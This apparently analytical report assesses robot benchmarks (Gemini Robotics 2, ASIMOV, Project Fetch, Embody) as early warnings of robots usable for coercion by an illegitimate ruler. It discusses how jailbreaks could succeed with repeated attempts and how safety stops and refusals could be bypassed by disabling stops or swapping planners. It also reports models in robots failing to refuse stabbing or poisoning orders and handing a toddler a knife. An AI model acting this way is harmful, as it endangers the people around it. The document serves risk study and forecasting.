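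A demonstration in Beijing in July shows how much the robots depend on cooperation. *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安* (王, 郑 and 李, 2026) describes a presenter who pretended to cross on a red light. The robots signalled him to stop and politely asked him not to cross. When he stepped back, they gave a thumbs-up. If he had kept walking, the robots could have repeated the request twice and then filed a record.

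The Hangzhou robots don't fine riders. This is a choice, because speed cameras have produced fines automatically for decades, and a robot that can photograph a violation could presumably start that process too. Cao says the aim is to give people a timely reminder before a bad habit forms, rather than punish them afterwards.

Some of the restraint is legal. Popa writes that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, but cites no statute. Leaving the decision to a person also avoids the question of who is responsible when a robot accuses the wrong rider. An executive at AiMOGA, a Chinese robot maker that hopes to export police robots, told Reuters that robots sold abroad would need to be certified, fit into local police computer systems and comply with data-protection law.

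Political reasons are harder to separate from the others because officials rarely state them. Popa notes that every Chinese city with such robots presents them as working alongside officers. Tong described empathy, judgement and leadership as the officers' part of the job. Such statements reassure the public and the officers, who might otherwise see the robots as a threat to their jobs. The statements may also be sincere, since a minister can believe that prisoners need human contact while knowing that voters like to hear it.

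Benchmarks can only help forecast when the technical obstacles will be overcome. The legal and political ones could last for decades after that, or disappear overnight. A ruler who has seized power could change the law by decree or ignore it, and would have little reason to reassure officers he wanted to replace. For early warning, it is therefore useful to ask what the robots already on the street could do if the rules changed. In Hangzhou they could order people to go home, film those who stayed and send the pictures to the police. That would help a ruler find people, but officers would still have to detain them.

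### Records of how much human help the robots need

Announcements count what the robots did, such as hours worked and warnings given. A forecaster would learn more from how much human work each robot requires. That can be written as

$$H = e + \frac{i\,t}{60} + m$$

Here $e$ is the average number of people accompanying the robot, $i$ is the number of times per hour someone has to step in, $t$ is the length of each intervention in minutes, and $m$ is the time people spend on setup, charging and repairs, in person-hours per hour of duty. $H$ is the average number of people who must cooperate for one robot to work.

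The K5 in the New York subway had an $H$ of at least 1 because it had an escort, so it replaced nobody. Waymo's driverless taxis need only about 0.02 remote assistants per car, not counting repairs and cleaning. A hypothetical patrol robot would have an $H$ of 0.2 if it worked alone, called for help twice an hour for three minutes each time, and needed an hour of maintenance for every ten hours of duty. A ruler could then run 1,000 such robots with about 200 people on duty at a time.

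Nobody can place Hangzhou on this scale, because the police and the companies have released figures for working hours, warnings and enquiries, but apparently none for interventions, escorts or downtime. 王 described one morning, which included half an hour of set-up and an employee at the controls, but a single morning is too little to estimate an average from. Such figures are rarely published. The evaluation of robot dogs at the Caltrans yard is an exception because outside researchers wrote it, whereas a vendor would have had little reason to advertise the missed patrols.

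The Hangzhou police could also publish a direct measure of compliance with almost no extra work. Their robots count reminders, so the system should be able to calculate what share of people comply after the first, second and third. Comparing junctions with and without a visible officer would show how much compliance depends on the officer. If compliance stayed high for months with no police nearby, machines would have improved at a part of guarding that no current benchmark tests.

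SUPCON has nearly 50 robots in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of 2026. Whether that growth brings machine policing closer depends on how many people it takes to run the robots. If four times as many robots need four times as many helpers, $H$ has not fallen and the police are no less dependent on people.

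## Gemini Robotics 2: how a frontier developer tests its own robot models

Public descriptions of Hangzhou's traffic robots mention no robot foundation model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds such models for humanoids and released a family of three, Gemini Robotics 2, on 30 July 2026. Its published results are unusually detailed and include tasks its robots usually fail, so they show what a large developer measures in its own robot models and what it does not.

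### How the planner and the VLA divide the work

The family's main VLA, also called Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas the company's earlier models controlled only the upper half. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Told to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

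Longer jobs need a planner. Google DeepMind's model card (a short document on a model's design, tests and limits), *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes its planner as a vision-language model based on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash. ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") outputs only text, so it can't move a motor itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer gives it a list of tools, such as a VLA, navigation software or Google Search. The planner uses live video to choose the next step, passes that step to one of the tools, and checks whether it worked before moving on or trying again.

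ER 2 can also use tools other than Google's VLAs. In another demonstration, it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through the software that already controls its walking and arm, and Spot fetched popcorn. A security company could try the same with a patrol robot it already owns, because ER 2 is open to any developer. Only early-access partners can use the VLAs.

Google DeepMind tested the planner with three different executors. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribes the scores from the company's charts:

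| What carried out the planner's instructions | ER 1.6 (April 2026) | ER 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlling the robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a physical robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Even when a person carried out the movements, ER 2 scored 26 points below perfect, so better motor control alone would not make the system reliable. If the tasks were comparable, simulation also underestimated the system, putting ER 2 about 17 points too low and showing only half of the improvement since April. The usual worry is the opposite, that robots do better in simulation than in reality.

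### Whole bodies, new bodies and teams

The same trained model controlled all the robots in these tests. Apollo 2 picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a more complex five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it used a dustpan successfully in 32% of attempts. A two-armed robot with simple grippers did better at fine work, with an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion.

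Most of the tests described so far measure moving around and handling objects separately, but a guard has to do both, so the shelf and floor tasks are closer to guarding than more tabletop tasks would be. None of the 11 published tasks involves a door or a person in the way.

A planner can compensate for an unreliable VLA by letting it retry. If Apollo 2 had up to three independent attempts at picking something up from the floor, its chance of success would be

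$$1-(1-0.457)^3 \approx 0.84$$

This assumes that the planner detects every failure. In one test, ER 2 correctly distinguished success from failure on video 82.4% of the time. If it detected failures at that rate, the chance of success would fall to about 75%. Retrying also takes time, which matters much more when somebody is climbing over a fence than when a robot is tidying a room.

On-Device 2, the smallest of the three models, runs on the robot's own computer without an internet connection. Engineers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for two robots that were included only in this final stage of training. As the hours of training data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version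 reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, respectively. These percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 15 and 45 attempts, so the tests may have been small. With 15 attempts, a score of 53.3% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, but the improvement over the previous version is still hard to attribute to chance.

Fast adaptation would let a police force switch robot makers without starting again. Running the model offline would also make it harder for Google DeepMind to cut off a customer than it is for Physical Intelligence, whose models run on remote servers.

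Adapting a model to a new body is easier with new examples than without any. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, an overview of the family, says the model can complete tasks it was not trained on but gives no success rate. The press coverage reposted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* is more cautious, saying that AI models still need specific training for most complex tasks. The best published figures are for the previous VLA, version 1.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports average progress scores of 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the model had to adapt its movements.

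The evidence that these robots can work together is a demonstration in which Apollo 2 and a two-armed Franka robot shared a job. The release posts describe robots communicating and handing work to one another, but give no success rate for this teamwork. In a force of patrol robots, many more than two machines would have to coordinate.

Google DeepMind replaced the VLA with Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, where robots pick and pack parts. That task differs from the July tasks, so the figures don't show how much the model improved.

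### What the model cards report about safety

The On-Device 2 card lists collision rates, quality of movement and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions among the company's measurements on particular robots, but gives no figures. It excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control because the company evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots. That is reasonable for this model, but the whole-body VLA, for which those risks matter most, appears to have no public card of its own.

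The card also recommends layered safeguards. A planner such as ER 2 should judge whether an action makes sense, ordinary control software should handle balance, force and collisions, and the hardware should have its own safety mechanisms. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. It also warns that the models' ability to detect people and stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

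The company reported that ER 2 scored 97.9% in a test of whether the model obeys physical limits while planning, up from 47.2% for ER 1.6. In a test of noticing people within a metre, it scored 93.0%, up from 51.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was not built for robots, scored 95.9% and 77.1%. ER 1.6, the April model, was therefore worse than a general-purpose model at following safety limits, and the company fixed most of the problem within four months.

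A 7% error rate is still high for a machine that works among people. If that rate applied to each encounter, a robot that met 200 people in a shift would fail to notice about 14 of them. In the ER 2 card, Google tells customers not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. According to Utomo, Google's documentation also requires customers to keep identifiable people away from the robot until those people have been notified and have consented. An intruder is unlikely to have consented. These terms of use would forbid much guard work, but a government that had taken power illegally might not respect them.

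### How the ASIMOV benchmarks work

Google DeepMind names its robot safety tests after Isaac Asimov, the novelist whose fictional robots obey built-in laws. For the first version, in 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues generated undesirable situations from pictures of real scenes and from hospital reports of injuries. In one part of the dataset, listed in TensorFlow's catalogue as *asimov multimodal manual val*, each item pairs a picture with an instruction and a true-or-false answer to whether it is undesirable. Some prompts include a "constitution", a written set of rules for the robot, and others add a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's rules.

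Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a second version that tests physical common sense, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand a child hot coffee. They used generative models to turn accounts of real injuries and robots' operating limits into pictures and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. The model has to recognise the danger and judge when to step in. In an example on Google DeepMind's safety page, Gemini Robotics 1.5 was given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, and it identified electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 for humanoids* (Salivio, 2026) links the company's description of ER 2 as its safest robotics model to this second version.

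ASIMOV-Agentic, released with ER 2, tests a planner that has tools to call. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists what the planner must do:

- refuse tasks that break operational limits
- trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when somebody comes too close
- avoid sending the VLA tasks that it probably can't do
- ask a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

The release posts give no scores for it, and the ER 2 card refers readers to a separate safety technical report for these evaluations.

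ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November, with Gemini Robotics 2.5. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of the time. That is a good score against a casual user, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the text versions. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates don't describe normal use. Still, the results suggest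 that ASIMOV's questions about pictures and videos could make a model look safer than it would be in control of a robot. ASIMOV-Agentic is less open to this objection because the planner has to act.

### Accidents, refusals and the ability to coerce

"Robot safety" can refer to three separate questions. Suppose somebody orders a robot to shut a man in a room. An accident test would check whether the robot crushes his fingers in the door. A refusal test would check whether it declines to lock him in. A capability test would measure how often it can keep a volunteer in the room when he wants to get out. A robot that locks the man in without injuring him could do well on the accident test, even though a ruler might want a robot that does exactly this.

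| Test | What it mainly measures | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and quality of movement, On-Device 2 | Accidents | No figures in the card |
| Noticing people within a metre | Accidents | 93.0% for ER 2 |
| Following physical safety limits | Accidents | 97.9% for ER 2 |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Accidents, and refusal when a task breaks the operator's limits | No scores in the release posts |
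| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | Refusal under pressure | 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Task success rates | Physical ability with cooperative objects | 32% to 92% for the whole-body VLA |

Most of the published tests are about accidents, and outside researchers also focus on them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) re-examines recorded runs from other benchmarks for cases where a robot finished its task unsafely, but its simulated scenes contain no people. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is broader, with 13 hazard categories that include unsafe instructions and misleading images as well as physical contact.

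A robot that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide, but so far this protection is weak. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled real robot arms and received five kinds of dangerous order. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time. No Gemini model was tested, so Google's models might do better.

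Gemini's refusals also depend on a separate planner, which, according to the On-Device 2 card, judges whether an action is acceptable. A customer could instead connect the VLA to a different planner or have a person type the instructions. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), which covers the earlier version, listed misuse and jailbreaking as a risk, but the 2026 card doesn't. The limits that ER 2 follows so well are also written by people, and a planner that follows an instruction to stay a metre away from people might follow an instruction to stay in a doorway just as reliably.

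None of the published tests measures whether these robots could coerce anybody, but they do measure some of the skills needed. Noticing a person within a metre helps a robot avoid hitting them, and would also help it guard an entrance. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and restarted it once the area was clear. A guard that behaved this way would be useless, because an intruder could stop it by walking up to it. But the stop is a configurable safety setting, and an owner who didn't care about injuries could try turning it off. A capability test would therefore have to disable such stops and remove refusals, which would make it more dangerous for the volunteers than any test Google DeepMind has published.

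### Whether the Frontier Safety Framework was applied

Google also has a company-wide process for severe risks, separate from its layers of robot safeguards. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in its current form in April, sets out how Google identifies dangerous levels of capability in its most advanced models and checks whether a model has reached them. The ER 2 card, the On-Device 2 card and the two release posts don't mention the framework by name, so they don't show whether Google applied it to the robot models, or in which domains.

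Google did apply the framework to the model ER 2 is built on. AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026) reports that Google says it developed Gemini 3.5 under the framework, with added safeguards on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But ER 2 was then trained further on embodied reasoning, and an assessment of Gemini 3.5 Flash can't show what that training added. The assessment also doesn't cover On-Device 2, which is based on Gemma, a different line of models.

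Applying the framework in full might not have answered the question about coercion either. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains as of November 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation, which means influencing people, not handling objects. It also covers exploratory work on misaligned models. A humanoid that could hold a door against a crowd would not have crossed a threshold in any of the four domains on that ability alone.

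## Project Fetch: a language model programs a robot dog

Google DeepMind trains models to move robots, while the AI company Anthropic has tested whether its general-purpose model, Claude, can write the software needed to use an ordinary commercial robot. In August 2025 it gave two teams of employees a robot dog each and one day to make it fetch a beach ball. In June 2026 it reported that a newer version of Claude had done most of the same programming almost alone. Turning inspection robots into guards would first require similar programming, though neither experiment involved guarding.

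### Two teams and a beach ball

The first experiment was an uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the groups:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without AI}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average result, such as the number of tasks it completed. The method comes from medical trials, and AI developers also use it to study whether models add to biological risks. The measured effect can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

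Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with eight researchers and engineers who had little robotics experience. One team of four could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and their own knowledge. Both teams first drove a robot dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch a ball by itself.

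The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that advice, gave up on the easiest method too early, and still hadn't connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

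The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing the steering program and working out the robot's position. But its steering program was worse, because the driver had to rely on occasional still pictures while the other team had live video. On the position task, the team with Claude had an almost complete solution in about the same time, but the coordinates were flipped. The team switched to a colleague's approach instead of correcting them, then returned to the first solution after that approach failed. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects.

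They also nearly caused an accident. They told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

### Claude alone

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks by itself. The model got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. In three separate trials, a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task, while Claude did the rest of the work.

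| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Connect to the camera | Yes, after a hint | Yes | Yes |
| Connect to the lidar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a steering program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the ball by steering with that program | Yes | Yes | Not timed |
| Track the robot's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
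| Detect the ball | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the ball without human steering | No | No | No |

Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four timed tasks that both teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. With ball detection included, Opus 4.7 took 12 minutes 7 seconds, against 264 minutes for the team with Claude. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time. However, it chose an outdated method for detecting the ball, which probably slowed one of the trials.

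Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using a controller had learned to nudge the ball, see where it went and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers programmed a successful autonomous fetch, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably manage it too, with more time and supporting software. The Claude model they tested, Opus 4.7, wasn't Anthropic's strongest. They left out Claude Mythos Preview because their set-up would have made the comparison unfair.

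### Software for a robot that already walks

Both experiments used a Unitree Go2, a robot whose built-in controller turns an instruction such as "walk forward" into joint movements. Neither the teams nor Claude had to train a policy for the legs. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), which describes an AI-written control station for drones, compares such built-in software to the part of the human brain that controls breathing during sleep. It suggests that AI might not yet be ready to write this low-level software.

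Project Fetch therefore tested whether people and models could work out how unfamiliar hardware communicates, get usable data from its sensors, and write programs that use both. These are mostly programming skills, and Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress to general improvements in the model rather than a special effort on robotics. Someone who followed only the embodied benchmarks could easily have missed this progress.

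A patrol requires more than that. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could steer the same type of robot around an office hallway by vision alone, and none completed a loop.

### New jobs for bought robots

dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, cites WIRED as reporting that the Go2 costs $16,900 and can carry out site inspections and security patrols. A ruler could buy such robots, or seize them from companies, well before deciding to use them against people. What he would then need is somebody to reprogram them, and engineers can refuse just as soldiers can.

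The first four programming tasks took at most about 24 person-hours for the team without Claude and 12 for the team with it, if all four members worked throughout. With Opus 4.7, one person finished them in less than ten minutes and mostly approved commands. If this carries over to other robots, a ruler would need far fewer willing engineers, and the delay between acquiring robots and giving them a new job could shrink from weeks to days. The number of suitable robots already in warehouses would then be worth tracking, along with what the newest robots can do.

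Saving time matters less to a government with a uniform fleet, because it could spend six hours programming one Go2 and run the same program on a thousand others. Faster programming would help more if the government had seized many different models or had no competent engineers. Manufacturers can also make programming harder by locking a robot's software. The Go2 is a popular robot with several ways to connect and plenty of instructions online, but Claude might not have got past the first step with a locked robot.

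None of this shows that the robot could handle people. Nobody tested whether a person would obey it or could step round it. Claude couldn't control even a ball, which didn't run, hide or push back. The team with Claude had trained its software to recognise green balls, but at first the robot couldn't find one on green artificial grass.

A later Anthropic experiment, *Project Pilot*, comes closer to guarding and policing. Models had to program a small drone to find a particular person in an office from a photograph and follow them. Claude Fable 5 did better than the reference software at detecting and following the person, but it flew the drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. The drone moved slowly, and the tests covered only one office with few people in it.

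The models wrote software that made the drone follow people, which they could not have done by choosing each movement themselves. One of the benchmark's developers explains in the discussion thread *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* that models were bad at giving the drone instructions one at a time, and that doing so made it far too slow to follow anybody.

### What two teams and three trials can support

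Anthropic acknowledges that two teams are a small sample, and the comparison is effectively between one team with Claude and one without. A commentary on a weight-training trial, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, explains that with only one group per treatment, researchers can't separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the groups. One of Anthropic's teams may have had a better organiser or made a luckier first guess, and that team had an even chance of getting Claude, so a useless model would have appeared to help about half the time.

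Ten teams could have provided much stronger evidence. If five had used Claude and each had beaten every team without it, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. In a one-sided test, that would just meet the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about the effects of AI. Ten teams would have required 40 people, still fewer than the median of 110 in the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with 16 practitioners.

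The choice of participants probably exaggerated the benefit. Anthropic's staff use Claude every day, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people who rarely use AI, since they would need time to learn Claude and would miss it less. Participants also knew which team they were on and whose product was being tested. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), whose five participants were also its co-authors, warns that insiders may behave as the researchers hope. The hint given to the team without Claude, however, would have narrowed the gap.

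*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking a yes-or-no statistical answer. Project Fetch is more convincing by that standard because it identified where the team without Claude got stuck and why. The bad advice online that misled the team would probably mislead other beginners too. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude helped with connecting to the robot, but not that it generally halves the time such work takes.

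The second phase has different weaknesses. Three successes in three trials are weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a true success rate of only 37% would achieve them about 5% of the time. More trials are needed to support Ilie and colleagues' description of Claude as "quite reliable" on these tasks. The researcher also plugged in the laptop, which may have settled one of the choices that had confused the human teams. The newer model may also have trained on better material about the robot, possibly including Anthropic's account of the first phase. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap in speed, because Opus 4.7 would still have finished well ahead of the team with Claude if that team had worked five times as fast.

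### Does help to people come before autonomy?

One inference Anthropic drew from the 2025 experiment was that "uplift often precedes autonomy", meaning that models can often soon do alone what they now help people do. Ilie and colleagues add a middle stage, in which people help the models, and report the same pattern in cybersecurity.

The results fit the pattern of a model helping people with a task before it can do the task alone. In 2025 a team with Claude could connect to the robot and detect the ball, while the model alone couldn't get past connecting. Ten months after the first experiment, Anthropic reported that a newer model did both without help. This order is hardly surprising, because a model that can do a task alone can usually help somebody else do it. The pattern is useful for forecasting only if we can tell from the help a model gives which tasks it will later do alone, or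 how soon.

Project Fetch provides little support for the first point. The team with Claude was slower at writing the steering program and at tracking the robot's position, so a forecaster who relied on the times would have expected those tasks to be automated last. Opus 4.7 did both alone, at least ten times as fast as either team. All five programming tasks had been automated by the second test, so the results can't show whether the tasks with the most uplift were automated first.

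The delay may also have been much shorter than ten months, because nobody reported testing the models released between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. Even ten months would be little time to pass a law. A better test would ask people without robotics experience to program the autonomous fetch with a newer model's help. If they succeeded before any model did so alone, and a model later did, their success would have predicted the model's.

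### Could the ability arrive abruptly?

The other inference was that robotics might be an area of "abrupt improvement" if models came close to automating AI research, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. Two measurements ten months apart can't distinguish a jump from steady progress, even if going from failing the first task to succeeding at five looks abrupt. Opus 4.1 might also have managed some of the later tasks if somebody had connected the robot for it.

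Steady progress on separate steps can also look like a jump in success on the whole job. If a job has five independent steps and the success rate on each rises from 60% to 90%, the success rate on the whole job rises from about 8% to 59%.

*Project Pilot* supports this explanation. Andon Labs, which ran the tests for Anthropic, divided the drone job into five parts and tried 15 models on them. Newer models did steadily better. In the best of ten simulated runs, the latest models matched the reference software on four parts, but reached only about 47% of its score on the fifth, building a map from video. Anthropic expects that once models improve at that part, they will suddenly be able to do the whole job. The models' average runs were about six months behind their best ones, so an occasional success could give some warning before models can do the job reliably.

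Progress between models can also be uneven. On Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks, average scores rose sharply between some generations of Claude and barely changed between others. Forecasters would therefore need to test each part of a job with every new model. For the beach ball task, they would need to record how far the ball was from the starting patch after each push. Ilie and colleagues report only that the pushes were poorly controlled, which gives little idea of how close Claude was to succeeding.

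## Claude Plays Robotics: a simulated test suite for general-purpose models

In the ball-fetching experiment, Claude could tell a robot dog to walk forward because the manufacturer's software controlled its legs. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues described Embody, a suite that tests how well general-purpose models control robots with and without that kind of help. They had twelve models from five developers control several simulated robots. These were ordinary chat models, so a police force could have rented one and connected it to machines it already owned.

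### Robot bodies and control interfaces

The simplest bodies are a pendulum to balance on its end, a one-legged hopper, and a pair of pinball flippers that have to keep a ball in the air. Berman and colleagues invented the pinball task because the other two are common in models' training data. The suite also includes a Unitree Go2 robot dog with 12 motorised joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a fixed arm with seven, which attempts LIBERO's kitchen tasks.

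A model can control these bodies through four interfaces:

| Interface | What the model does | What produces the fine movements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each torque, force or hand movement | The model |
| Written controller | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs a reward and trains a new policy by trial and error | The new policy |
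| Policy control | Gives instructions to a policy that somebody else trained | The existing policy |

To make the robot dog walk, a model could set 12 joint torques dozens of times a second, write a program that sets them, or award points for staying upright and let a policy learn from them. It could also send the command "forward, half a metre per second" to a ready-made walking policy. This last method requires far less of the model, though the result might look the same on video. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), another simulated suite, covers a similar range, from joint torques to key presses like those in a computer game.

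Embody's composite score puts each result on a common scale and averages across bodies and tasks. In general form that is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{x_k - x_k^{\min}}{x_k^{\max} - x_k^{\min}}$$

where $x_k$ is the model's result on task $k$, and the minimum and maximum are the ends of that task's scale. Berman and colleagues leave the exact scales and weights to the documentation of their code. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. That doesn't mean Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks, because the average includes measures such as how long a robot stays balanced.

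The composite also leaves out the navigation tasks, which have a separate score from 0 to 100. A model could raise its composite by balancing a pendulum for longer without getting better at patrolling a yard, so the navigation score is the more useful early sign of guarding ability.

### Driving the joints without help

No model stood the humanoid up from the floor, but newer models kept it upright for longer when it started on its feet. The robot dog was easier. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. When Opus 4.6 chose the torques directly, it could keep the dog balanced but couldn't stand it up. Opus 4.6 never stood the dog up in trials where it started on its back.

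With direct control of the arm, each model made 200 attempts at LIBERO tasks and completed between 0 and 5.5% of them. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes. Newer models generally got further before failing. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

Much of the progress on the toy tasks came from retries. On the pendulum and pinball tasks, old and new models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved more on later attempts. Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts were good. A robot can still be useful if it needs several attempts to learn how a gate latch works, but much less so if it needs several attempts to stop an intruder.

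Models have since become better at recovering from mistakes. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra state the aim of each arm movement across 12 sets of handling tasks. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved a different object, category or order from the one Astra had stated. Most failures were physical, such as a missed grasp or a bad alignment, and Astra corrected 58% of them before the attempt ended.

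Nearly every model did worse on the toy tasks when it trained a policy with reinforcement learning than when it wrote a program, although GPT-5.4 learned to play the pinball task well. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and more striking example of successful training. In its simulated football matches, models controlled two humanoids joint by joint against an opposing side. They won four of 20 matches when given a graphics processor, training software and an example of how to train, and none of 20 without them. In all four wins, the models used walking policies they had trained themselves.

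This is one of the few robot tests with an opponent, although the opponent is another simulated robot with a fixed policy. It also suggests that a model that fails to control a robot directly may still be able to produce the same movement in other ways. A ruler's engineers wouldn't have to start with control of individual joints, since ready-made walking policies are available for most commercial robot dogs.

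### When a model supervises a VLA

Berman and colleagues also paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA that does well on LIBERO. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the model could accept, edit or replace it. Every model did far better this way than with direct control, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone.

A simple calculation shows how a capable supervisor can do harm. Let $v$ be the VLA's success rate by itself. The model steps in on a share $c$ of the attempts that would have failed, and needlessly on a share $b$ of those that would have succeeded. Once it steps in, the attempt succeeds with probability $r$. The change in the success rate is then

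$$\Delta = (1-v)\,c\,r \;-\; v\,b\,(1-r)$$

The first term is the share of attempts the model rescues, and the second is the share it spoils. Suppose the VLA succeeds 90% of the time. The model steps in on 80% of the attempts that would have failed and 20% of those that would have succeeded, and it finishes the task in 30% of the attempts it takes over. It then rescues 2.4% of all attempts and spoils 12.6%, a net loss of about 10 percentage points. If the same model supervises a VLA that always fails, it has no successes to spoil, and the success rate rises from zero to 24%.

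Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the standard tasks because it overrode MolmoAct more often than it should have. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, several models had some successes, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The oldest Claude models followed MolmoAct about equally often on familiar and new tasks, so they weren't distinguishing good advice from bad.

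Astra has since done better as a supervisor. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), researchers at the robotics company Galbot compared it with the VLA π0.5 on parts of three benchmarks:

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 two-armed tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, 10 one-armed tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
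| RoboCasa365, 15 household tasks | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

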